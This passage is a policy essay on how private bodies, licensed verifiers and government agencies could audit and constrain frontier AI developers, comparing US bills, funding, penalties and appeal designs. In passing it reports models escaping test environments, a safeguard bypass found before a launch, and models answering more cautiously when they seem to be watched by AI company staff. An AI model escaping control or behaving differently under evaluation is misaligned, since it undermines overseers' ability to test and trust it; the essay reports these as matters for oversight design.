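4. The body can withdraw the protection if the developer breaks the standards. The protection also doesn't apply if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
5. The commission audits the bodies too, and can revoke the licence of one that behaves negligently, for example by ignoring violations.

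A developer that left such a body would lose its legal protection, whereas leaving the planned Standards Authority might have no consequences. But the protection would not cover a developer whose own model escaped and did damage. Ball suggests that legislators could also limit the protection, for example to incidents that cause less than $500 million in property damage.

Ball wants several licensed bodies to compete, so that they keep costs down and try different methods. One objection is that developers will choose the most lenient body. Ball answers that revoking a body's licence would remove the protection from all its clients, even those that had done nothing wrong. A careful developer would therefore have a reason to avoid a body known to be lax.

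Whether this reason is strong enough depends on how the risk of revocation compares with the savings from choosing a lenient body. Suppose the protection is worth $200 million a year to a developer, and a lenient body costs it $40 million a year less than a strict one. If a revocation would cost the developer one year's protection, the lenient body is cheaper unless its yearly chance of losing its licence is at least 20 percentage points higher than the strict body's. The commission would have to revoke licences quite often to create a risk that large, and it might be reluctant to, because with five developers and two bodies, one revocation could expose about half of the industry to lawsuits.

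Ball drew heavily on *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In their version, the government also licenses competing private regulators, but companies must hire one. Companies can choose which regulator to hire, and can switch. This prevents a careless company from staying out, but companies still have the same incentive to choose a lenient regulator.

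Supporters of these markets want to judge the private bodies by results. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his paper. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Freedman called for competing verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes". This could work for fraud, because a commission could count cases every year, but it would work much less well for catastrophes, which are too rare for yearly counts to be useful.

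California considered a similar exchange. An early version of its Senate Bill 813, from 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" and given the developers they certified a defence against some lawsuits. Under the more modest law passed in 2026, a state agency will convene working groups to set standards for outside verifiers, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering audits. Neither law appears to require a developer to hire an auditor.

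### A legal duty to accept audits

Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year and sets rules on what auditors can see and what the public learns from the results. California and New York also have laws on frontier developers, but only Illinois's requires outside audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend how the state could license verifiers.

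Congress has not passed any of the federal proposals. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan wrote in June, shows in detail how compulsory audits could work, though other bills have since replaced it. It would have applied to developers that had trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and had revenue above $500 million a year. Twice a year, each developer would have had to hire a verifier licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body. The verifier could have demanded unredacted records and access to staff and systems. If the verifier later learned that a model it had passed was no longer safe enough, it would have had seven days to tell the center.

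The draft had some serious weaknesses:

- A model's risks were acceptable if its expected benefits outweighed them. Verifiers would thus have to estimate a model's benefits as well as its dangers, and could pass a very risky model if they expected enough good from it.
- The fine for breaking the audit rules was at most $1 million per violation per day. One violation lasting a whole year would cost up to $365 million, which the largest developers might prefer to a long delay.
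- Audits could start as late as a year after the law passed, and the audit rules would expire after three years, so developers might face only two years of audits.
- Nobody could sue a licensed verifier over a catastrophe unless it had caused death or serious injury through wilful misconduct.

The last rule removes one possible remedy for lenient auditing. One argument for it is that few firms would take the work if a single mistake could bankrupt them. The draft relied instead on the threat of revoking verifiers' licences. But a similar threat did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest while the plants chose and paid them. Under the draft, developers would still have chosen their own verifiers.

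In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI called the draft the best federal framework on frontier safety proposed so far. But he thought it would do more harm than good as written, because it would override so many state laws.

### Who could block a model?

Obernolte and Trahan turned part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act in July. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the act would override fewer state laws than the draft and let the government suspend a model's development or deployment. The same day, Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) described a separate bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in some emergencies.

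In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. To block a model under the bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of a catastrophe from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). No other agency could suspend a model. Developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, and evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk.

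Critics thought the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the court would not defer to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm its developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the court would not also have to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. Evaluators would not need a licence and could certify themselves. Bullock predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

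The evidence from Gujarat and factory audits suggests that Bullock is right about the evaluators. Anthropic, which had faced export controls in June, has a better case for involving a court, because a judge could protect a developer from officials who act rashly or for political reasons. But "imminent" is a very hard test to meet for a model that nobody outside the company has used yet. Hashim says the draft has good provisions on company security and on models escaping containment. After the criticism, Anthropic said its wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

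By early December, Congress had three stronger proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who would assess the developer or its models | Who could block a model |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked Anthropic draft | Evaluators who certify themselves | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asked |
| FRONTIER Act, revised by Trahan | Independent verification organisations | The government |
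| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | The government, whose approval every release would need |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators working inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary |

The strictest bill, the SAFE AI Act, would set federal safety standards, make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and let the government limit how fast models' capabilities grow. But most of it would take effect only after 18 months, and it has one Republican backer. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, so verifiers would have much freedom to decide what is safe enough.

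Under the FRONTIER and MONITOR bills, private organisations would do the checking and leave any blocking to the government. This would give a private body much more force than it could have alone, but the result would depend on whether the government has enough skilled staff to understand the reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation receives $15 million a year and that the June draft would authorise $100 million. INPO had about $100 million in 2010.

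### How AI differs from the earlier cases

The small number of developers makes private regulation easier. INPO's president could gather the head of every nuclear utility in one room, and a body for frontier AI would have even fewer companies to watch. But an evaluator with only five possible clients has a reason to avoid upsetting any of them, and if one left, the scheme would lose much of its coverage. The Institute for Security and Technology adds that with roughly five frontier developers, the government could perhaps test models faster and more independently than a new market of private assessors. A private body therefore needs a better justification than the government's lack of staff, which Congress could fix with more funding.

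Private regulation is harder in AI because developers gain from moving first. A timber company can wait a year and still have its trees, but an AI developer that waits may lose customers to a rival. Ball writes that "every month matters" in AI development. He is arguing against letting one court case hold up the industry, but the same time pressure is why a developer would resist a safety body that asked it to wait.

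AI models can also do harm before anyone buys them. Models have already escaped from test environments, and a developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it. A certificate that works at the point of sale, as FSC's label does, would come too late to prevent this harm. Ball suggests regulating the whole company instead of each released model, partly because developers now update their models almost weekly. The SAFE AI Act would require testing before a company deploys a model internally as well as before it releases one.

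Secrecy also makes compliance harder to check. Researchers used satellites to check what happened in certified forests, but outsiders can't inspect an unreleased model without the developer's help. Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some things secret, including the risk of theft. A law can force them to give evaluators access, but access isn't enough if the tests are poor. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it remains "notoriously difficult" to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know. An engineering college in Gujarat could re-measure a chimney's emissions with standard equipment, but AI evaluators have no equally settled way to check one another's work.

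The antitrust problem with agreed delays mostly makes private regulation harder. Ball points out that even sharing safety information directly could cause legal trouble, so developers need a government or private body to pass it on. This gives them a reason to want such a body, but not a reason to obey it when it asks for a delay. Government approval of the body's rules would reduce the legal risk.

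Open-weight and foreign developers are probably the biggest difficulty. Anyone who has a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) can often remove its safeguards with little computing power, and the developer usually can't monitor how people use it. Many foreign developers are also beyond the reach of an American body or law. If an outsider releases a model that helps people make biological weapons, the members' caution won't prevent an attack, whereas certifying one forest does some good even if others remain uncertified. Membership would still reduce accidents with the members' own models. Ball also expects the most dangerous new capabilities to appear first at the leading companies, so a body that covered only them could give everyone else some time to prepare.

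## Which design features would let an AI body constrain a developer?

A body can constrain a developer if the developer usually loses less by obeying it than by defying it or leaving. Good evaluators help, but even a body that finds every violation can't hold back a model if its members lose nothing by ignoring it. Yet several of the most detailed recent proposals cover evaluators much more fully than penalties.

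### When obeying is cheaper

Suppose a body tells a member to delay a model, and the delay would cost the member C. If the member releases the model anyway, the body detects the breach with probability p and then punishes it with probability q. The penalty is S. But a member that can leave won't accept a penalty larger than the cost of leaving, L, so the most it can lose is the smaller of S and L. A purely self-interested member therefore complies only if

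C ≤ p × q × min(S, L)

Suppose a delay costs $300 million, p is 0.5 and q is 0.8, so a breach leads to punishment 40% of the time. S and L must then each be at least $300 million ÷ 0.4, or $750 million. If leaving costs only $100 million, the body can't enforce a delay costing more than $40 million, even if its rules set a fine of $10 billion.

The model leaves out a lot. Developers may hold back an AI model because they think it's dangerous or fear for their reputation. Anthropic did this in April 2026, when it restricted its most capable AI model to a small group of cybersecurity partners, according to *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis 2026). Anthropic widened access only in July. C also depends on rivals, since a delay costs less if they are waiting too. A board may hesitate to impose a huge penalty, so raising S can lower q. The model also assumes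 that the body never punishes anyone by mistake.

### Board seats and voting

On GNI's board, four company members can block an expulsion that everyone else wants. An AI body could avoid this by giving developers a minority of the seats and no separate veto. For example, if developers held four of 15 seats and a new rule needed ten votes, the other 11 members could pass it against the developers' united opposition, even if one of the 11 didn't support it. Developers would have no vote on penalties or on the results for a particular model.

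In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a July 2026 Council on Foreign Relations article, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose reserving some seats for allied governments and public interest groups. They think few people in the United States or abroad would respect a certificate from a body that looked like a rubber stamp for industry.

Developers might refuse to join a body they pay for but don't control. Public members can also lose their independence. Nguyen and colleagues mention concerns about "composition drift" at FINRA, whose public members may acquire conflicts of interest that change the board's priorities. This risk is probably greater in AI, because so much of the expertise is inside the companies.

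Accounting has a stricter arrangement. Gadinis describes how the board that writes international accounting standards broke away from its industry funders in 2001. Its members became full-time, gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009, a group of securities regulators can veto appointments to the board but has no other power over it.

### Funding

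Meta was free to cut the Oversight Board's funding in early 2026. An AI body needs money that a developer can't reduce after a bad result, so its members could agree to a levy fixed for five years and pay each year's share in advance. A budget of $100 million, similar to INPO's, would cost five developers $20 million each, far less than the delay in the example above costs.

Nguyen and colleagues would put funding and access to models in the same multi-year agreement, so that a developer couldn't quietly withdraw either. They would let companies pay for shared testing tools, but only neutral, non-industry funders would pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean. Separate institutions with a record of public interest work would carry out the evaluations.

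This split makes sense, because a developer gains more from a weak definition of safety than from weak testing software. But Nguyen and colleagues don't identify who would supply the neutral money. Government funding would make the body dependent on politicians, who can cut it. A compulsory levy with a formula set in law looks like the best option, although a legislature would have to pass it. A developer could stop paying a voluntary levy by leaving the body.

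### Access to models, records and people

Secrecy laws would probably have stopped GNI's assessors from finding Yahoo's reported email scanning, however careful they were. AI developers have more freedom to give outsiders access. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed embedding outside evaluators in frontier companies. At Anthropic, they would get access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

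Six days later, the AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The signatories ask developers to give evaluators access to the same systems, data, tools and physical spaces as senior employees who do comparable work, with exceptions for customers' data. They also ask that evaluators be able to talk to staff one-on-one and report directly to the company's board.

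The industry's position gives companies more discretion. In the Frontier Model Forum's account of its members' practices, developers "may engage" outside assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results. A developer that chooses when evaluators look and how deeply has a lot of control over p.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that auditors should examine the whole company. They want auditors to have access to training processes, records of how the company uses its computing power, and minutes of safety decisions, as well as the models. They also define four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and they recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Only the fourth would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, so even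 a good audit must still rely partly on the developer's honesty.

Giving a body access to every developer's unreleased models would make it one of the world's most attractive targets for spies, as Nguyen and colleagues point out. Evaluators can reduce this risk by working on the company's premises, but then they may become too friendly with its staff. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, quotes the legal scholar Lilian Edwards, who calls embedding "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The factory audits suggest that familiarity has an effect, but perhaps a modest one. Rotating evaluators and having colleagues elsewhere review their work should help.

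Even an evaluator with perfect access to a model could fail to see how it behaves with other users. Krywko reports that Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who the user seemed to be. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to be an AI company employee. The effects were small on average, but newer models' visible reasoning no longer shows that they have recognised the user.

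### Choosing and paying evaluators

Gujarat's reform made auditors far more honest. An AI body could copy it by assigning evaluators from an approved pool, paying them from the levy and having a second team repeat some of the tests.

The AI Evaluator Forum's letter doesn't go this far. Its conditions bar a developer from owning or governing an evaluator, having other significant business with it, or making any payment depend on its findings. But the developer can still choose the evaluator and replace a strict one, as Gujarat's plants could. Perhaps the letter's most important condition, then, is that funding must continue after an unflattering report, though it doesn't explain who would provide the money. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* notes that many assessors are small organisations that could easily become dependent on the companies they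 assess.

Brundage and colleagues also recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction, and an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes using insurance instead. If the law required developers to carry liability insurance, insurers would lose their own money when they judged a developer too leniently. This is a good incentive for ordinary losses such as fraud, but a weaker one for catastrophes, because an insurer can't lose more than its capital.

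The main objection to assigning evaluators is that there are too few of them. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. If only three organisations can test for biological risks, assigning one at random changes little, and strict rules on past ties to developers might exclude all three.

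Using several evaluators at once, as the Forum's letter recommends, may do more good. If two teams each have an independent 50% chance of finding a problem, at least one will find it 75% of the time. In the example above, that would cut the necessary penalty and leaving cost from $750 million to $500 million. But teams that use the same methods would miss the same problems, so the real gain would be smaller.

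### Publication

Engineers for the Bangladesh Accord published what they found in each factory, whereas GNI lets companies keep any non-public detail out of its reports. The AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators to publish their findings, evidence, methods and terms of access. It would let developers request redactions only within a time limit and only to protect interests such as privacy, security and intellectual property. *Assessing AI* (Bogen 2025) also recommends that assessors disclose their assumptions and which version of a system they tested. The version matters because the developer may have changed the model since the test.

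Some evaluators already publish independently. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and follows the Forum's standard, released its own report on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Britain's AI Security Institute found a way around that model's safeguards before launch and published the result, according to Gadinis.

A full report could help an attacker, for example by explaining how to get a model to design a pathogen. Nguyen and colleagues therefore suggest three tiers: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of the most dangerous abilities. They want to define the tiers from the start, because officials tend to classify more and more when nobody has set limits.

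Under Amodei's proposal, Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. Chiodo told Krywko that a company which starts by reserving the right to redact has "already lost the game". This goes too far, given the pathogen example. But Edwards seems right that redactions will be "a political and commercial question", so the developer shouldn't make the final decision. The body could decide disputed cases, and each report could state how many passages were redacted and why.

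### Rules that fix the consequence in advance

The White House accord requires signatories to hire auditors before it requires any standards to audit against. If a body decides what a result means only after seeing it, it will be arguing with the developer when the most money is at stake. A better rule would specify the consequence of a result beforehand. For example, if a model completes any of ten network intrusions without human help, the developer may not release it until a second test shows that its safeguards prevent such intrusions.

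The threshold is hard to set. Suppose a model passes if it fails at a dangerous task 20 times in a row. A model that succeeds 10% of the time would still pass 12% of the time (0.9 to the power of 20). One that succeeds 1% of the time would pass 82% of the time, and a 1% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try a thousand times. Evaluators would need about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing this second model succeed at least once.

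The choice of what to test also matters. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), guidance from the Center for Democracy and Technology, says a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. A frontier AI body that tested only for biological weapons risks could have the same problem if the first serious harm came from a model escaping its test environment. The guidance also notes that there is little agreement about which risks are most important or how they might arise.

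Developers could reasonably object that a fixed threshold will sometimes delay a harmless model, and that a company can train a model to pass a known test. Brundage and colleagues want to protect audit criteria from gaming and let auditors define their own measures. Both aims are compatible with a fixed rule if the body publishes which abilities it considers dangerous and the consequences of finding them in a model, but keeps the test tasks secret.

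### Graded penalties

Responsible Care's only penalty for a company that ignored its codes was expulsion, which it never used. A body with five members would be even more reluctant to lose one. It needs smaller penalties that it would be willing to use, such as a public notice with a deadline, extra testing at the developer's expense, a fine, or the loss of one model's certificate.

In the model, a fine can deter more breaches than expulsion if the board is more likely to impose it. Suppose expulsion would cost a developer $2 billion, but the board would expel only one proven offender in ten. If the board detects half of all breaches, the threat of expulsion deters those that would save the developer up to $100 million (0.5 × 0.1 × $2 billion). A $700 million fine imposed on nine proven offenders in ten would deter breaches that save up to $315 million (0.5 × 0.9 × $700 million), provided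 that leaving would cost the developer more than the fine.

Current American penalties are far smaller. Enterprise AI World's *California Becomes First State to Pass Landmark AI Regulation into Law* reports that the state can fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million per violation, including violations of the developer's own safety framework. With p at 0.5 and q at 0.8, a single $1 million fine deters only breaches that save the developer up to $400,000. Prosecutors might count one release as several violations, but they would need to count 750 for the expected fine to match the $300 million cost of the delay.

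A rich developer may treat any fine as a fee for releasing early. The power to stop a release is more useful, because the developer then has to accept the delay as well as the fine. In the original example, the delay would cost the developer $300 million, which would count towards the $750 million, so a further penalty of $450 million would be enough.

### Appeals

ICANN's review panel could find that the board had broken its rules on .org prices, but could only recommend a remedy. An AI body's appeal panel should be able to overturn a decision quickly. A developer might get two days to correct factual errors, which Brundage and colleagues also recommend. Three experts who took no part in the original decision would then rule within ten days.

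The hardest question is whether a model's release should stay delayed during an appeal. If it does, a mistaken finding costs the developer sales that it can't recover. If the delay lapses, the appeal may come too late, particularly for an open-weight model, since nobody can recall the copies. Frazier (2026), in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, suggests that Congress set deadlines for agency review, send disputes over exclusion to a designated federal court, and decide in advance whether a developer may deploy with interim safeguards. Deploying with these safeguards seems reasonable for minor or reversible risks, but not where one release could do catastrophic harm.

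Evaluators should also be able to appeal when the body lets a model through. If only developers can appeal, every correction will favour release.

### Speed of revision

FSC's members rejected mandatory tracing in 2022 and could not vote on it again until 2025. An AI body that voted that rarely would be using tests designed for models that hardly anyone still used. Brundage and colleagues suggest that each audit finding should state the conditions under which it holds and expire automatically when those conditions change. Nguyen and colleagues would certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead of one model at one moment. That's sensible for products that change every week, but Responsible Care also certified processes, with no visible effect on emissions, so an AI body would need to test models as well.

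A technical committee could update the tests every month while the full board decides what level of risk is acceptable. Small campaign groups would struggle to follow monthly changes, and companies could use them to weaken the rules quietly. To guard against this, the body could let the committee tighten a test immediately but require published reasons and a board vote to loosen it. Developers would complain that this favours stricter rules even when a test turns out to be useless. A compulsory review of each test after a year would partly address that objection.

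### A government backstop

INPO's inspectors knew about the problems at Peach Bottom for more than two years before the federal regulator shut the plant. In AI, a government agency could approve the private body's rules, receive its evaluators' reports and require a certificate for any model sold in the country. L would then be the value of that market. Demis Hassabis's original plan was roughly similar. According to Nguyen and colleagues, developers would have submitted models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of deployment in the United States. The planned Standards Authority has no such government backing, and Austin thinks it is unlikely to get any (*AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, 2026).

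A government backstop makes a self-regulatory body slower. Frazier describes how a 1934 law left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves, with the SEC's powers held in reserve. After failures, Congress expanded those powers in 1975, and more of the exchanges' rules came to need federal approval or review. Rulings like the one in Alpine's case against FINRA also push toward more federal review. Frazier worries that an AI body would end up with the delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

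Political control may be the greater danger. Gadinis argues that since the Supreme Court's decision in Trump v. Slaughter in June 2026, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the president. An agency could approve a dangerous model from a favoured company or block a safe one from a critic. Austin adds that the administration can tolerate cooperation it likes and still use antitrust law against a joint slowdown.

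Gadinis points to accounting as a way around this, because no government writes the international standards. But those standards have force because more than 140 jurisdictions require companies to follow them, so they rely on many governments instead of one. An AI body could also seek backing from several governments. If the European Union, Britain and Japan all required its certificate, no single president could make it worthless. They would first have to agree on one set of tests, though, and the EU already has its own code.

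### A dangerous result a week before release

Suppose an evaluator finds a week before release that a new model can break into hospital networks without human help. The developer expects a fix to take two months and cost $300 million in lost sales.

In a voluntary club, the developer hires the evaluator under a confidentiality agreement. The evaluator reports its findings to the developer's safety team, and the club may never hear about them. If the club does, other members can urge the developer to wait or, at most, expel it. Nobody else can force the developer to wait, though it might well choose to, as Anthropic did in April.

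In a contractual body, the evaluator must report the finding to the body within a day. The result matches a written rule, so the body orders a delay on the second day. The developer disputes the test, and an emergency panel upholds it on the sixth day. If the developer releases the model anyway, the body can claim damages, and customers that signed the agreement must stop buying, much as clothing brands had to drop unsafe factories under the Accord. The contract also needs a long notice period, or the developer could withdraw on the third day. The weakness of this design is that arbitration could take more than a year. American courts also generally refuse to enforce contractual damages far above a reasonable estimate of the loss.

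With a supervised self-regulatory organisation, the evaluator informs the body and a government agency at the same time. The body orders a temporary delay, which the agency must confirm or lift within five days. Once the agency confirms the delay, releasing the model is illegal. The developer can challenge the delay in court but can't avoid it by resigning from the body.

These invented values show how the three might compare:

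| Body | p | q | S | L | Costliest delay it can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary club | 0.5 | 0.2 | $50 million | $50 million | $5 million |
| Contractual body | 0.9 | 0.6 | $1 billion | $600 million | $324 million |
| Supervised self-regulator | 0.9 | 0.8 | $2 billion | $10 billion | $1.44 billion |
| Supervised self-regulator, reluctant agency | 0.9 | 0.1 | $2 billion | $10 billion | $180 million |

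The contractual body only just succeeds, and would fail if delay were slightly more expensive. The last row is the most worrying, because an agency that lifts most delays could leave a supervised body weaker than a contractual one. This could easily happen. Austin quotes a Federal Trade Commission official as saying, "We need to win this SI race absolutely" (SI means superintelligence). A supervised body should therefore keep some contractual penalties that it can impose without the agency's permission.

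### One body or a network?

In September 2026, more than 30 countries, most of them European, called for stronger controls on frontier AI and suggested exploring a new international institution. Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, supports their call for compulsory testing but would rather build many centres of expertise and connect them.

Komaitis's best example is internet security. After the Morris worm disrupted much of the internet in 1988, a coordination centre opened in the United States, but it never became a global authority. Networks, industries and countries set up their own response teams, and in 1990 a forum began to link them. For AI, he imagines national and regional institutes that share methods and incident reports. A researcher in Nairobi might notice risks in a local language that a Silicon Valley evaluator would miss.

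Frazier proposes a network of private testing bodies within the United States, each supervised by a specialised federal agency. For example, one body would test for cyber risks under the federal cybersecurity agency, and another for biological risks under the health department. The Commerce Department's testing centre would set common minimum standards and decide which models the system covers. Frazier thinks specialised agencies could supervise such bodies better than one new regulator, but accepts that developers might look for the most lenient body.

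A network of institutes is good at finding problems, because every participant gains from hearing about a new weakness. It is less suited to ordering a delay, because the developer loses money and will use any disagreement between institutes to argue for release. Giving every specialised body a veto would instead stop too many safe models. If three bodies each wrongly stop 5% of safe models, and their errors are independent, together they stop about 14%. Some dangers, such as a model escaping its developer's control, are also not the responsibility of any one agency.

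The best arrangement is probably many evaluators and one authority in each jurisdiction that can delay a release. Evaluators could publish their disagreements, but the developer would know whose decision counted. A single authority would also suit a field with so few experts, because several small regulators would compete to hire the same people.

### Is ICANN a useful template?

Komaitis (2023), in *Why Internet Governance Must Inform AI Governance*, drew three lessons from the internet's first decades: different groups need to work together, poorer countries should take part from the start, and civil society needs a seat. Including these groups is worthwhile and could make an AI body more legitimate, but the lessons don't explain how the body would make a developer obey. ICANN holds open meetings, but it can bind registries that vote against a policy because it controls entry to the root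 zone.

By 2026, Komaitis was more cautious about the comparison. He writes that AI is far more concentrated than the internet and that the aim is not to recreate ICANN or give everyone an equal seat. His caution fits Milton Mueller's argument that the multistakeholder label never described how the internet was governed.

ICANN's contracts are still worth copying. Registries agree in advance to follow rules that ICANN adopts later, including ones they oppose, and AI developers could make the same commitment to an AI body. But a registry that refuses has no other domain name root worth joining, while a developer can keep selling its models. The commitment would therefore have to be a condition of something developers need, such as a legal licence or sales to a group of large customers.

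Other parts of ICANN would be bad models for an AI body, particularly its funding and its slow, non-binding reviews. The dispute over the .org price caps lasted more than six years, but an evaluator with a week left before a model's release needs an answer in days.
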